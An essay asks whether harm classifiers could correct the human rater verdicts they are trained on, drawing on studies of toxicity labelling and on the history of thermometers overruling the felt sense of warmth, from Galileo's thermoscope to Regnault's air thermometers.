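# Could a harm classifier correct the human verdicts it was trained on? The history of the thermometer as a model

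## What is a harm classifier, and what would it be to correct the people it learned from?

A harm classifier is a model that scores how harmful a text or a described act is. News sites use such models to hold back abusive comments, and AI companies use them to screen what people and chatbots write to each other. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes one that scans conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs of suicidal thinking and brings up a banner that points the user to human help. To train these models, human raters judge whether each example is harmful, and training fits the model to their verdicts.

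A model and the raters will eventually disagree. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. One comment read, "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." None of the crowd raters who read it called it toxic (toxicity is the narrower sort of harm that most public classifiers score). Claude Haiku 5.5, a general-purpose language model using the raters' own question and definitions, flagged it.

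Many readers will side with Haiku over the raters on the lead paint comment, since it is an insult and the raters saw it without the remark it answered. But Haiku also flags "I recommend you also read this awesome article", and both flags go away when "you" becomes "they". Haiku tends to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity, which produced one flag that seems to catch an insult the raters missed and another that is plainly a mistake. Readers tell the two apart by their own sense of harm, which is another human verdict.

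People first trusted early temperature instruments because the readings roughly agreed with felt warmth. People later used instruments of the same kind to show that felt warmth was often wrong, and accepted the correction. Could a harm classifier correct human verdicts about harm in the same way? One difference is that a classifier learns its scores from the verdicts it would have to correct, whereas the liquid in a thermometer expands whether or not anybody feels warm.

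### From verdicts to a score

The best-known harm classifier is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened to outside users in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw paid people to judge comments by this definition and used their verdicts as training data. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that almost 9,000 people rated comments for one public dataset, with three to ten raters for most comments. If seven raters in ten call a comment toxic, the model should learn to give it a score near 0.7.

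A model learns by changing its adjustable numbers to reduce a penalty. The smaller of the two versions described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) has about 102 million of these numbers. For each training comment, the model produces a score $p$ between 0 and 1. The penalty is $-\ln p$ if the label is "toxic" and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is "not toxic". For a comment labelled "toxic", a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts the numbers to lower the total penalty, over 38 million records in Perspective's case. The penalty is calculated only from the model's scores and the human verdicts, with no separate measure of harm.

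Whoever uses the classifier picks a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. At a threshold of 0.7, a comment that scores 0.72 is removed and one that scores 0.68 stays up. The meaning of the score is disputed. Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub thread, explains a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" as a prediction that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the score does not correspond to how common harm is, how severe it is, or how far raters agree. They add that researchers have often chosen thresholds ad hoc and not reported them.

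Developers then test the model on comments it has not seen and count how often it matches the labels, which also come from people. Lees and colleagues used 1.3 million test records from human raters. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of French comments, reports that two raters agreed on about 90% of a sample and concludes that no classifier could be expected to score much above 90% on the data. It attributes this limit to the subjectivity of toxicity. That may be right, but a classifier that judged better than the raters would face the same limit, because every improvement on a rater's verdict would be counted as a mistake.

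When a classifier disagrees with its raters, the usual explanation is that the classifier is wrong. Early versions of Perspective, for example, scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's team went back to the training data and found nothing wrong with the labels. Most comments in the data that named a race, religion or gender really were toxic, and there were too few harmless examples, so the model learned the identity terms as a sign of toxicity. Anyone who claims that a classifier has corrected its raters has to rule out this kind of error first.

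### Whose judgment goes in

Perspective, the most famous product built on this kind of crowd label, will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than a thousand partners have used the service, calling it almost two billion times a day. The crowd's verdicts will remain in use after Perspective closes, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, trains on data that Jigsaw published. Hartmann and colleagues also report that researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for new models, then graded those models with Perspective. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors did well because the standard contained the same errors.

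AI companies have relied more on written policies and on people who know them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier from a taxonomy of unwanted content, with labelling instructions and checks on label quality. A classifier of this older design is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of examples labelled under it, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. For Safety Reasoner, a newer internal tool, OpenAI trained a model to reason from the policy to a verdict and rewarded it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI has used clinical judgment in a comparable way. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, though they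 helped to improve ChatGPT itself and not a separate classifier.

Language models now produce a growing share of the labels. A developer writes a rule, and a model reads it alongside the text and returns a verdict. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this use, but acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. For the multilingual test set in *BabelSafe* (2026), five language models voted on whether each item broke a stated safety rule, and the majority's answer became the label. Human checkers agreed with these labels 81.6% of the time on average. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports a pipeline that used even less human labour. One model wrote the reasoning and the verdicts, another accepted or rejected them, and a human reviewer checked the second model's decisions on 82 cases.

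Human verdicts are still part of the process, but they have mostly moved to other stages. One is writing the rule, because its wording strongly affects what a model flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of the social network Bluesky's moderation policy. With only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did, and adding the detailed rules of enforcement roughly halved the flagging. On a random sample of posts, the best model did about as well from the written policy as from examples of past decisions (0.60 against 0.59 on F1, a measure that combines how many flags were right with how many violations the model caught). Those scores also depend on human verdicts, since two of the researchers labelled every post and a third settled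 their disputes.

### Slips, inconsistencies and shared errors

To "correct the raters" can mean three quite different things.

Correcting a slip means showing that one rater departed from what raters generally judge. For example, a tired rater might mark a thank-you note as toxic when the nine others who read it do not. Even careful raters slip. When the main rater for *ToxiFrench* went through 500 comments a second time, 2 to 3% of the verdicts changed. A classifier trained on many raters' verdicts can easily catch such slips, but a rater who is outvoted has not necessarily been careless. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts that some raters called "hateful" and others "merely offensive", and compared the words each rater had highlighted as the reason. Raters who disagreed had highlighted much the same words, with slightly more overlap than raters who agreed.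 They had read the same post but differed on what counts as hateful. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish raters who made mistakes in the task from those who read a vague rule differently and those who hold different values, and they object that a majority vote treats all of these alike.

Correcting an inconsistency means showing that raters' verdicts conflict with a standard they themselves accept. For example, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is also likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling scheme let raters apply the label if either condition held. A rude joke that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic. Raters who accept the definition have a reason to withdraw that verdict.

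Missing context can have a similar effect. In a set of replies that Yue and Vance used as a check, the original raters, who saw each reply alone, called 7.2% toxic, while other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called only 1.2% toxic. If replies should be judged in context, the higher figure is suspect.

Correcting a shared error means showing that a verdict most raters hold on reflection is mistaken. Suppose that in 1850 someone had asked a thousand schoolmasters whether caning a slow pupil harms him, and nearly all had said no, even after thinking it over. If caning does harm pupils, those schoolmasters shared an error, even though none of them had answered carelessly or contradicted his own principles.

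Pooling verdicts shrinks random error, which varies from rater to rater, because in a large enough group the overly harsh and overly lenient verdicts cancel out. It does not shrink shared error, which most raters make in the same direction. Dataset builders long treated all disagreement as random error, an assumption that has drawn growing criticism, as *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts. But raters can also agree and be wrong. Yue and Vance tested seven language models, and all of them over-flagged comments containing "you". Even when each model was limited to as many flags as the crowd gave, comments that the crowd considered harmless drew 3.3 to 5.1 times as many flags when they contained four or more second-person words as when they contained none. A vote among those models would preserve the bias. Labels from other panels of models, like those in *BabelSafe*, could contain shared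 errors too, and so could labels from a panel of people.

People outside a panel of models can notice an error the models share, and sometimes people outside a group of raters can do the same. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had posts about eight social groups rated both by members of the group discussed and by outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and on posts about Asians the outsiders more often missed a harm that members saw. A crowd made up of outsiders could share that error indefinitely. Suvarna and colleagues use the members' verdicts as the standard. That seems sensible for many purposes, but it means deciding whose verdict counts and using some people's verdicts to correct other people's.

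What if there is no better-placed group to ask? Yue and Vance come close to this problem when they consider whether direct address might carry a real toxicity that crowd raters overlook. They conclude that it does not, and they have a good deal to go on. Among comments on which no rater had cast a single negative vote, Haiku still flagged 8.3% of those without a second-person word and 42.9% of those with four or more. Toxicity did not rise with the depth of a thread for raters who saw the context, as it did under Haiku, and Haiku's rise also persisted among comments that the site's moderators had approved. This is strong evidence that Haiku departs from human judgment, which is what Yue and Vance needed to show. Yet every item in it is a human verdict of some kind. If people in general were blind to a harm in being spoken to that way, all of these checks would come out just the same. (The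 "awesome article" makes that hard to believe about the pronoun. Other cases will be less obliging.)

A more basic worry is that a shared error might be impossible. Jigsaw presents Perspective as a tool for predicting how others in a conversation will perceive a comment. If toxicity is only a matter of how people perceive a comment, a large and representative group of raters cannot be wrong about it, any more than voters can be wrong about who won the most votes. Is harm like that? Moral realists hold that some things are harmful or wrong whatever anybody judges, so they can easily say what the schoolmasters were mistaken about. Opponents of realism need another answer, such as what the schoolmasters would have judged with fuller information. On that account, a shared error starts to look like a very deep inconsistency.

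Either way, more verdicts of the same sort will not expose it. That takes an independent check, meaning evidence about harm that does not come from the verdicts being tested. Jigsaw's definition offers the start of one, because an observer can count how many people leave a discussion without asking anyone what is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, the opposite of what the definition would suggest. Time on a site is a poor measure of harm, but the result could cast doubt on the definition however many raters had applied it without objection.

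## How did thermometers come to overrule the sense of warmth?

Before about 1600, people had to touch something to judge how warm it was. World History Encyclopedia's *The Thermometer & the Scientific Revolution* recounts that Galen, the Greek physician whose teaching dominated medicine for centuries, had doctors hold a patient's hand and judge the patient hot if it felt hotter than their own. Galen also graded heat and cold in four degrees, and later physicians drew up tables of the degree natural to a person of a given age, season and latitude, but they had no instrument to measure these degrees.

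Even Galileo trusted his sense of warmth when he had nothing else to go on. A Count Bardi had asked him why a summer bather feels cold when he steps from the shade into a river, colder still when he climbs out, and comfortable when he goes back in. Galileo began with a tub of water that has stood in a room for fifteen days. The water feels much colder than the air, so he gave the air 2 degrees of cold and the water 10. The sun takes 4 degrees off the river, which leaves 6. The bather goes from air at 2 to water at 6 and feels cold. When he returns to the shade, the film of water on his skin goes back to 10, and after that the river at 6 feels mild. Galileo's numbers fit the bather's sensations because he had based them on how warm or cold things feel. But water that has stood in a room for two weeks is at nearly the same temperature as the air, which he could not have discovered by touch.

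### The air thermoscope

A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but has no numerical scale. Benedetto Castelli, a former pupil, remembered Galileo demonstrating the principle in about 1603, in a letter that Bolton (1900), in *Evolution of the Thermometer*, translates. Galileo took a glass bulb the size of a hen's egg, with a neck as thin as a straw, and warmed it in his hands. He then turned it upside down with its mouth in a dish of water. As the air in the bulb cooled it shrank, and water climbed the neck. From then on, warming the bulb pushed the water down and cooling it drew the water up. (Museo Galileo's *Thermoscope* also cites a biographer who put the invention in 1597. Greek engineers had used the same effect in antiquity, though not to compare temperatures.)

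Jean Leurechon, a French Jesuit who described the instrument in 1624, gave his readers several ways to check that the moving water had something to do with warmth. He told them to carry the instrument from a very hot place to a very cold one and watch the water. They could also lay a hand on the bulb. He added that the water stands high in the morning and sinks towards midday, and that it nearly fills the tube in winter and almost disappears from it in great summer heat. All of these checks rely on feeling, but only to detect differences that are easy to feel, such as that between January and August.

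The checks were needed. One Aristotelian philosopher in Galileo's circle thought that heat attracts, so a warmed bulb should pull the water up. Anyone who read the instrument that way would have had to call snow hot, because snow cools the bulb and makes the water rise.

### Sagredo's wells

Giovanni Francesco Sagredo, a Venetian friend of Galileo's, heard in June 1612 about a thermoscope belonging to the physician Santorio. Within weeks he could make ten of them an hour. On 9 May 1613 he wrote to Galileo that his instruments showed differences of up to 100 degrees between places. He had also found that winter air could be colder than ice or snow.

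His most striking result concerned wells. People commonly believed that well water was warmer in winter than in summer, and they had two reasons. It felt warmer to the hand, and in winter it steamed. Galileo had already seen through the steam, since breath and drying linen also steam in winter and not in summer. That left the hand. On 7 February 1615 Sagredo wrote that he saw clearly with his instrument that the water was colder in winter, and that he supposed the same of springs and other underground water, "although our feelings seem to indicate the contrary". (Bolton translates the source of the water as a "fountain"; a summary by the University of Oklahoma's OU Libraries has wells.)

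In the same letter, Sagredo counted degrees up from the reading during a spell of extreme cold two years earlier. On this scale, the instrument read 130 in a room during a snowstorm and 100 when buried in snow. Snow mixed with salt lowered it by at least another 100 degrees, but the mixture hid the tube, so he could not read it exactly. The greatest heat of summer had reached 360. In April he reported that three instruments of different sizes, which he had watched for about a year, sometimes eight times a day, agreed to within two or three degrees.

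This agreement was less reassuring than Sagredo supposed. The dish of water was open to the air, so the column moved with air pressure as well as with warmth. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) lists this among several flaws. The volume of the trapped air is roughly proportional to $T/P$, where $T$ is the temperature measured from absolute zero and $P$ is the pressure. At 15°C, $T$ is about 288, so a 1% rise in pressure shrinks the air as much as a cooling of nearly 3°C, and ordinary weather changes the pressure by more than 1%. All three instruments would have been wrong by the same amount on the same day, so comparing them with one another could not expose this shared error.

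So Sagredo could have misjudged the wells by several degrees if he relied on a reading or two in each season. His result is still strong evidence that the water was not much warmer in winter, as it felt to the hand, but he couldn't tell how much colder it was.

### Three bowls of water

One reason to trust a thermometer over the hand is that a person's sense of warmth can be inconsistent, which can be shown without any instrument. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a minute, then put both into a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the hand that was in the hot water and warm to the other. In the physics lecture *Heat I*, Fowler asks how likely different people are to agree if one person's two hands do not.

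The same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. If the water has been stirred, it has no warm side and cold side, so the two sensations cannot both be right. A doubter can swap the hands' positions in the bowl and find that each hand still feels what it felt before. If both hands stay in for a few minutes, the two sensations become more alike, although the water has hardly changed. Someone who had never seen a thermoscope could conclude that what a hand feels depends on where it has just been.

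This corrects an inconsistency, since the bather already accepts that a stirred bowl of water is equally warm throughout. The bather could instead say that "warm" only ever means "warm to this hand". Both reports could then be true, but neither would be about the water, and a person who talked this way would have no opinion about whether wells are warmer in winter.

Comparing the two hands does not show which one is wrong, or whether both are. Given time, a thermoscope's column settles at the same mark in the lukewarm bowl whether its bulb was previously in the hot bowl or the cold one, so the instrument does not share the fault that the bowls exposed in the hand. It also gives the same reading on both sides of the lukewarm bowl, which supports the assumption that the water was uniform.

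Sagredo's wells are a three-bowl case spread over half a year. Water underground changes temperature much less than the air above it. In January people put a hand into it straight from freezing air, like the hand from the cold bowl, and it feels warm. In July they come to it hot, and it feels cool. Nobody can put a January hand and a July hand into one bucket, so feeling alone doesn't reveal the contradiction. Nearly everyone shared the mistaken belief about wells. The bowls give a reason to suspect the mistake, because they show the hand failing in this kind of situation, but it took the thermoscope to confirm it.

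### Why the hand errs

A good explanation of why people misjudge temperature by hand came much later. *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics* (Christensen, 2014) describes experiments on the sense of temperature that Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German physiologist, published in 1846. In one, Weber held a hand in water at 12.5°C for a minute and then moved it to water at 18°C. The second bath felt warm for several seconds, then cold for as long as the hand stayed in.

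Weber's explanation was that we feel hot and cold as departures from a zero point, the skin's own temperature, and that this zero point moves. Later physiologists found that nerve endings in the skin respond both to its temperature and to how quickly that temperature is changing. Within a comfortable range they adapt, so we soon barely notice a steady temperature. The skin is very good at detecting differences, and Weber found that most people could distinguish temperatures only half a degree Celsius apart. But it is poor at gauging absolute temperature, which makes it unreliable for comparing a well in January with the same well in July.

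The skin is also misled by how fast heat leaves it. Weber noted that a metal rod feels colder than a wooden stick at the same temperature, because metal conducts heat better. When skin at temperature $T_s$ touches an object at $T_o$, the surface where they meet goes almost at once to about

$$T_c = \frac{e_s T_s + e_o T_o}{e_s + e_o}$$

where $e$, the thermal effusivity, is the square root of a material's conductivity times its density times its heat capacity. In standard units, rough values are 1,200 for skin, 400 for wood and 14,000 for steel. If the skin is at 33°C and both objects are at 20°C, the surface of the skin drops to about 30°C against the wood and 21°C against the steel. The hand is right that its own surface is colder on the steel. The mistake is to conclude that the steel is colder than the wood.

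The same explanation applies to Galileo's tub. Water has an effusivity of about 1,600, so at 20°C it cools the skin to about 26°C, whereas still air at 20°C barely cools it at first. The bather also feels chilled in the shade because water evaporating from wet skin carries heat away. None of this requires the standing water to have 8 more degrees of cold than the air.

Weber needed a thermometer to do this work. As Christensen points out, he began by saying that the body does not sense temperature as a thermometer does, and then used thermometers as the standard for judging how well it senses temperature. Two centuries earlier, Leurechon had used feeling to test the instrument. The explanation also came late. Sagredo preferred his instrument to his hand in 1615, but he could not say what was wrong with the hand.

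### Respect for the older standard

People had reason to trust the thermometer because it agreed with feeling, yet Sagredo trusted it over feeling. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang defends this kind of move in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) with what he calls the principle of respect. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes the main passages. People who adopt an instrument start by respecting sensation as the earlier standard, but they do not grant it "unconditional authority". The new standard is neither deduced from the old one nor generalised from it, and may even contradict it. Chang requires "sufficient agreement", meaning that people should keep to the older standard as far as is plausible.

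"Sufficient" has no number attached, so the promoter of any new instrument could claim to have reached it. The clear cases left little room for that with the thermoscope. If it had ranked snow above an August afternoon, people would have thrown it out or decided that it measured something other than heat. It disagreed with feeling on a comparison that was hard to make by feel. Chang's principle is also conservative in that inquiry starts by affirming what people already have, a point stressed in the NYU notes on a later chapter. This is the first step in what he calls epistemic iteration, using an imperfect standard to arrive at a better one.

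The thermoscope could pass this test without being accurate. Air pressure also affected its readings, but the test didn't reveal this because the difference between winter and summer was much larger than the effect of changes in the weather. Broad agreement with feeling gave people a reason to take the instrument seriously when it disagreed, but they still had to decide, case by case, what a disagreement meant.

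People did not always dismiss a feeling as mistaken when it disagreed with the instrument. In a book of 1614, which Bolton quotes, Santorio listed several ways to judge how damp the air was. One was to notice that people felt more cold than his thermoscope showed. He accepted the thermoscope's reading as the temperature and took the difference between the reading and the feeling as a sign of moisture.

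### Where the degrees came from

Early thermometer makers used the sense of warmth only for the rough order of hot and cold, and took the degrees on their scales from other sources. They did not fit their numbers to how warm things felt, so this is not a case of people finding numbers more reliable than the feelings they were fitted to.

Asking people how warm they felt would not have produced the numbers on early thermometers. Leurechon's method was to divide a line along the tube into four or eight equal parts, and then each of the eight into eight more. Francis Bacon described a strip of paper marked off in degrees "at pleasure". Santorio put snow on the bulb and marked the top of the column, then brought up a candle flame and marked the bottom. On the 50-degree thermometers of the Accademia del Cimento, a Florentine scientific society founded in 1657, melting ice stood at 13.5 and the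 summer sun usually took the alcohol to about 40, according to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*. A Royal Society thermometer of the 1720s that Machin shows ran backwards, with "very hot" at 5 and freezing at 65.

The sense of warmth did leave some traces on thermometer scales. Leurechon took his four degrees from the physicians and his eight from the philosophers, and both schemes were older than the instrument. In about 1727, according to a table in the NYU notes, a John Fowler set the upper mark of his scale at the hottest water that a hand held still could endure. But he used feeling only for that mark and measured out the degrees below it with a ruler.

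Even if a maker had fitted the numbers to feeling, the instrument would still have shown the wells as colder in winter. A thermoscope shows only the order of temperatures, and relabelling its marks, however unevenly, keeps that order as long as hotter marks have higher numbers. If the column stands at a colder mark in January than in July, January will always get the lower number. To match what the hand felt, the maker would have needed one scale for winter and another for summer. Relabelling the glass does not change how the air in the bulb expands, whereas training a classifier on human verdicts changes the classifier itself.

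People stopped trusting their sense of warmth well before thermometers were good enough to replace it. In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle wrote that for degrees of cold "our sense of feeling cannot therein be depended upon". He trusted thermometers hardly more, calling them "very variable things", and doubted that they could provide a measure of cold comparable to those of time and weight. He wanted a degree of cold that he could describe to somebody who did not have his thermometer, and he tried to define one by the freezing of aniseed oil.

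## What were thermometers checked against once feeling no longer decided?

By the middle of the eighteenth century Europe had around thirty temperature scales, according to *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale*. Nobody could tell by touch which was best, because the thermometers differed by amounts too small to feel or at temperatures too hot to touch. Experimenters instead checked thermometers against boiling water, mixtures of hot and cold water, one another and eventually a theory of heat engines. None of these checks required anyone to say how warm something felt, whereas developers test harm classifiers against human verdicts. But each check relied on something that nobody could verify at the time, and most of the checks themselves used thermometers.

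### Boiling water and steam

A fixed point is a repeatable event, such as ice melting, that people assume always happens at the same temperature. Anyone can make a scale from two fixed points by marking the height of the mercury in melting ice and in boiling water, then dividing the distance between the marks into equal parts. Makers working separately should then produce thermometers that agree, as long as water always boils at the same temperature.

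Different makers' thermometers did not agree, and in 1776 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee of seven to find out why. Heberden, Planta and colleagues, in *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (1777), noted that the boiling points marked by even the best makers differed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit. When they tested several makers' thermometers in steam at the same air pressure, the readings differed by up to 3¼ degrees.

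Two causes explained much of this. Water boils at a higher temperature when the air pressure is higher, and makers had never agreed on a standard pressure. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, a member of the committee, had found that a rise from 29.5 to 30.5 inches of mercury lifts the boiling point by 1.59°F. Makers also dipped their thermometers to different depths. If only the bulb is in the water, the mercury in the stem stays cooler and expands less. Suppose 180 degrees' worth of mercury sticks out and is 100°F cooler than the water. Mercury expands by one part in 11,500 for each degree, so the reading is too low by $180 \times 100 / 11{,}500$, or about 1.6°F. The committee addressed both causes by specifying a pressure and heating the whole column.

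Other variations were harder to explain. The thermometer rose by 0.06°F for every extra inch of water above the bulb, at most about half the rise that the added pressure should have caused. It often also rose when there was more water below the bulb, and the committee could not say why. Readings from one thermometer in the same water on the same day could differ by half a degree depending on how the committee ran the trial.

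De Luc had found much larger variations a few years earlier, as Hasok Chang recounts in the University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling*. De Luc thought that air dissolved in water escapes in bubbles that look like boiling before true boiling starts, so he set out to remove the air. He sealed hot boiled water in a tube, let it cool until a vacuum formed above it, and shook it for four weeks. The thermometer had to be inside from the start, since adding it later would have let in fresh air. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled off explosively.

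Later physics explains this result. For a bubble of radius $r$ to grow, the pressure of the vapour inside it must exceed the pressure outside by at least $2\gamma/r$, where $\gamma$ is the surface tension of the water. At 112.2°C the vapour has a pressure of about 1.5 atmospheres, so only bubbles more than about four thousandths of a millimetre across can grow. Ordinary water has plenty of these because of its dissolved air and the rough walls of its container, but De Luc had shaken them out of his water.

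Water had seemed to boil at a fixed temperature partly because it was impure. The container also mattered. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* gives measurements that François Marcet published in 1842. Water boiled at 100.4 to 101.25°C in ordinary glass, and easily reached 103 or 104°C in glass he had treated with hot sulphuric acid. Purer water and cleaner glass, which improve most experiments, made the boiling point less reliable as a fixed point. The Royal Society's committee had avoided much of this problem by boiling its water in metal pots.

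The committee mainly recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water instead of in the water itself. The pot had a close-fitting lid and a short chimney, with a loose tin plate on top to keep air out. In steam, the speed of boiling changed the reading by a tenth of a degree at most, and the committee could detect no effect from the depth of the water.

The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes how the committee's two leading members, Henry Cavendish and De Luc, disagreed about why steam should have a steadier temperature than the water it comes from. Cavendish argued that when a bubble of steam rises through overheated water, some of the surrounding water evaporates and takes up heat, which cools the bubble's surface to the normal boiling point. He added that steam free of air turns back into water as soon as it cools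 below that point. De Luc doubted both claims, and had seen vapour cool without condensing. He proposed that they run the tests "without dwelling on causes", and they did. In 1842 Marcet found that steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C even when the water below was over 105°C. The committee had picked a good standard, but its reasons were partly wrong. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken showed that steam can cool well below the steam point without condensing if the air contains no dust. Cavendish had been working with ordinary dusty air.

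They specified steam at a barometer reading of 29.8 inches. The number was a convention, which they liked partly because it put their boiling mark exactly three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's on his own scale. It was not a matter of convention whether steam would hold steady at that pressure, and it did not do so perfectly. Readings on different days still differed, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit but once by 0.65, and the committee admitted that it had no idea why. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), quotes Chang's conclusion that if fixed points "do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured". (Whether clear moral cases could serve as fixed points for a harm classifier is a question for later.)

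The committee tested the boiling point with thermometers whose scales depended on the boiling point. This was less circular than it sounds, because the committee could find that steam held a steadier temperature than boiling water with any thermometer whose column returned to the same height in the same heat, whatever number was marked there.

### Mixing hot and cold water

Two fixed points do not settle the temperatures between them. The NYU notes on Chang's book compare mercury, alcohol and water thermometers marked at the same two points. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly, an experimenter would have to know the true temperature at each step, which would require a thermometer already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law, because the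 experimenter needs a law connecting expansion to temperature and cannot test it without measuring both.

De Luc tried to get round the problem by making water of a known temperature. If nobody loses or adds heat, the heat that hot water gives up equals the heat that cold water takes in. Mixing a mass $m_1$ at temperature $T_1$ with a mass $m_2$ at $T_2$ should therefore give

$$T = \frac{m_1T_1 + m_2T_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

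De Luc's scale put melting ice at 0 and boiling water at 80, so mixing equal amounts of water at those two temperatures should give 40. In the results he published in 1772, mercury read 38.6 at that point, olive oil 37.8, camomile oil 37.2, thyme oil 37.0, saturated salt water 34.9, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury was the closest, and De Luc declared that nature had surely given people this mineral for making thermometers.

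The formula holds only if water's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount by one degree, is the same at every temperature. If hot water needs more heat per degree than cold water, it also gives up more as it cools, and the mixture ends up above the halfway point. Dalton, in *A New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), objected that mixing water at 32°F and 212°F to find the true mean was "of little use" until someone settled this question. He thought that the specific heat rises with temperature, because hot and cold water shrink by about a ninetieth when mixed, and he believed that this squeezed out heat and warmed the mixture. De Luc's equal mixture read about 119°F on a mercury thermometer, against a calculated 122°F. Dalton thought that mercury would read only about 110°F at the true halfway temperature, which made its error 12 degrees rather than 3.

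Dalton credited an earlier experimenter, Adair Crawford, with seeing a worse difficulty. If water's specific heat rises with temperature, the mixture comes out warmer than calculated. If mercury expands more per degree when it is hot, the thermometer reads too low in the middle of the scale. The two errors could cancel, and the thermometer would then show exactly the calculated temperature even though both assumptions behind the test were false.

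Dalton's own evidence shows how sensitive such tests were to small errors. He put 2 ounces of ice into 60 ounces of water at 212, 130 and 50°F, and the water settled at 200½, 122 and 45.3°F. He calculated that melting the ice had taken 176½, 150 and 128 degrees' worth of heat, and concluded that the degrees on a mercury scale represented different amounts of heat. Melting ice actually takes about 144 such degrees at any of these starting temperatures, so the water should have settled at about 201.5, 122.2 and 44.8°F. His readings were out by one degree at most, but the calculation multiplies any error in the final temperature by 31.

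Dalton was right that De Luc had left a gap in the argument, but wrong about water. Water's specific heat changes by only about 1% between freezing and boiling, and mixing equal amounts at 0 and 100°C gives a temperature within a tenth of a degree of 50°C. A mercury thermometer is also within a few tenths of a degree of a gas thermometer at that temperature. De Luc's mercury thermometer read 1.4 of his degrees (1.75°C) too low, so his mixtures had probably lost some heat. That loss would have lowered every liquid's reading, but it was far too small to explain the shortfalls of 6.3 of his degrees for alcohol and 20.8 for water. His ranking of the liquids was therefore much more reliable than his figures for the size of their errors.

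### Thermometers against thermometers

Victor Regnault, a French physicist who published his main results in 1847, wanted a test that did not depend on any theory of heat. A thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least agree with other thermometers of its type. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Regnault built mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass, set them all to the same two fixed points, and compared them with an air thermometer at higher temperatures. The table, based on the NYU notes, shows what each mercury thermometer read when the air thermometer stood at four different temperatures, all in degrees Celsius:

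| Glass of the mercury thermometer | Air at 200 | Air at 250 | Air at 300 | Air at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary glass | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Swedish glass | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

In the same heat, one mercury thermometer read 360.50 and another read 354.00, so at least one of them was wrong. We can see this without trusting the air thermometer.

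Glass expands too, so the height of the mercury in the tube shows only how much more the mercury has expanded than the glass. Mercury expands about seven times as much as glass for the same rise in temperature, so a change in the recipe for the glass shifts the reading. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury, so the glass affects an air thermometer far less.

Regnault's air thermometers held air at a nearly constant volume and used its pressure to measure temperature. He filled one with air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at 0°C, and another with thinner air at 583 millimetres. Up to about 240°C, their readings differed by at most 0.17°C. At the top of the range they differed by 0.29°C, reading 339.68°C and 339.39°C. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was "a perfectly comparable instrument" and stopped using mercury thermometers above 100°C.

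He still used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes outside the bath. But the tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, and mercury thermometers agree well at such temperatures, so an error there would have made little difference to the result. He also assumed that a body can have only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks that neither logic nor experiment can prove it. It is hard to imagine giving it up, since the whole case against mercury depends on it.

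Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer, but passing the test doesn't show that a type is accurate. Sagredo's three thermoscopes passed a rough version of it while changes in air pressure were making all three wrong in the same way. Seven language models that all over-flag comments containing "you" would also do well on it, at least on those comments. Chang raises the possibility that two types of thermometer could each pass and still disagree with each other. The test would then give no way to choose between them.

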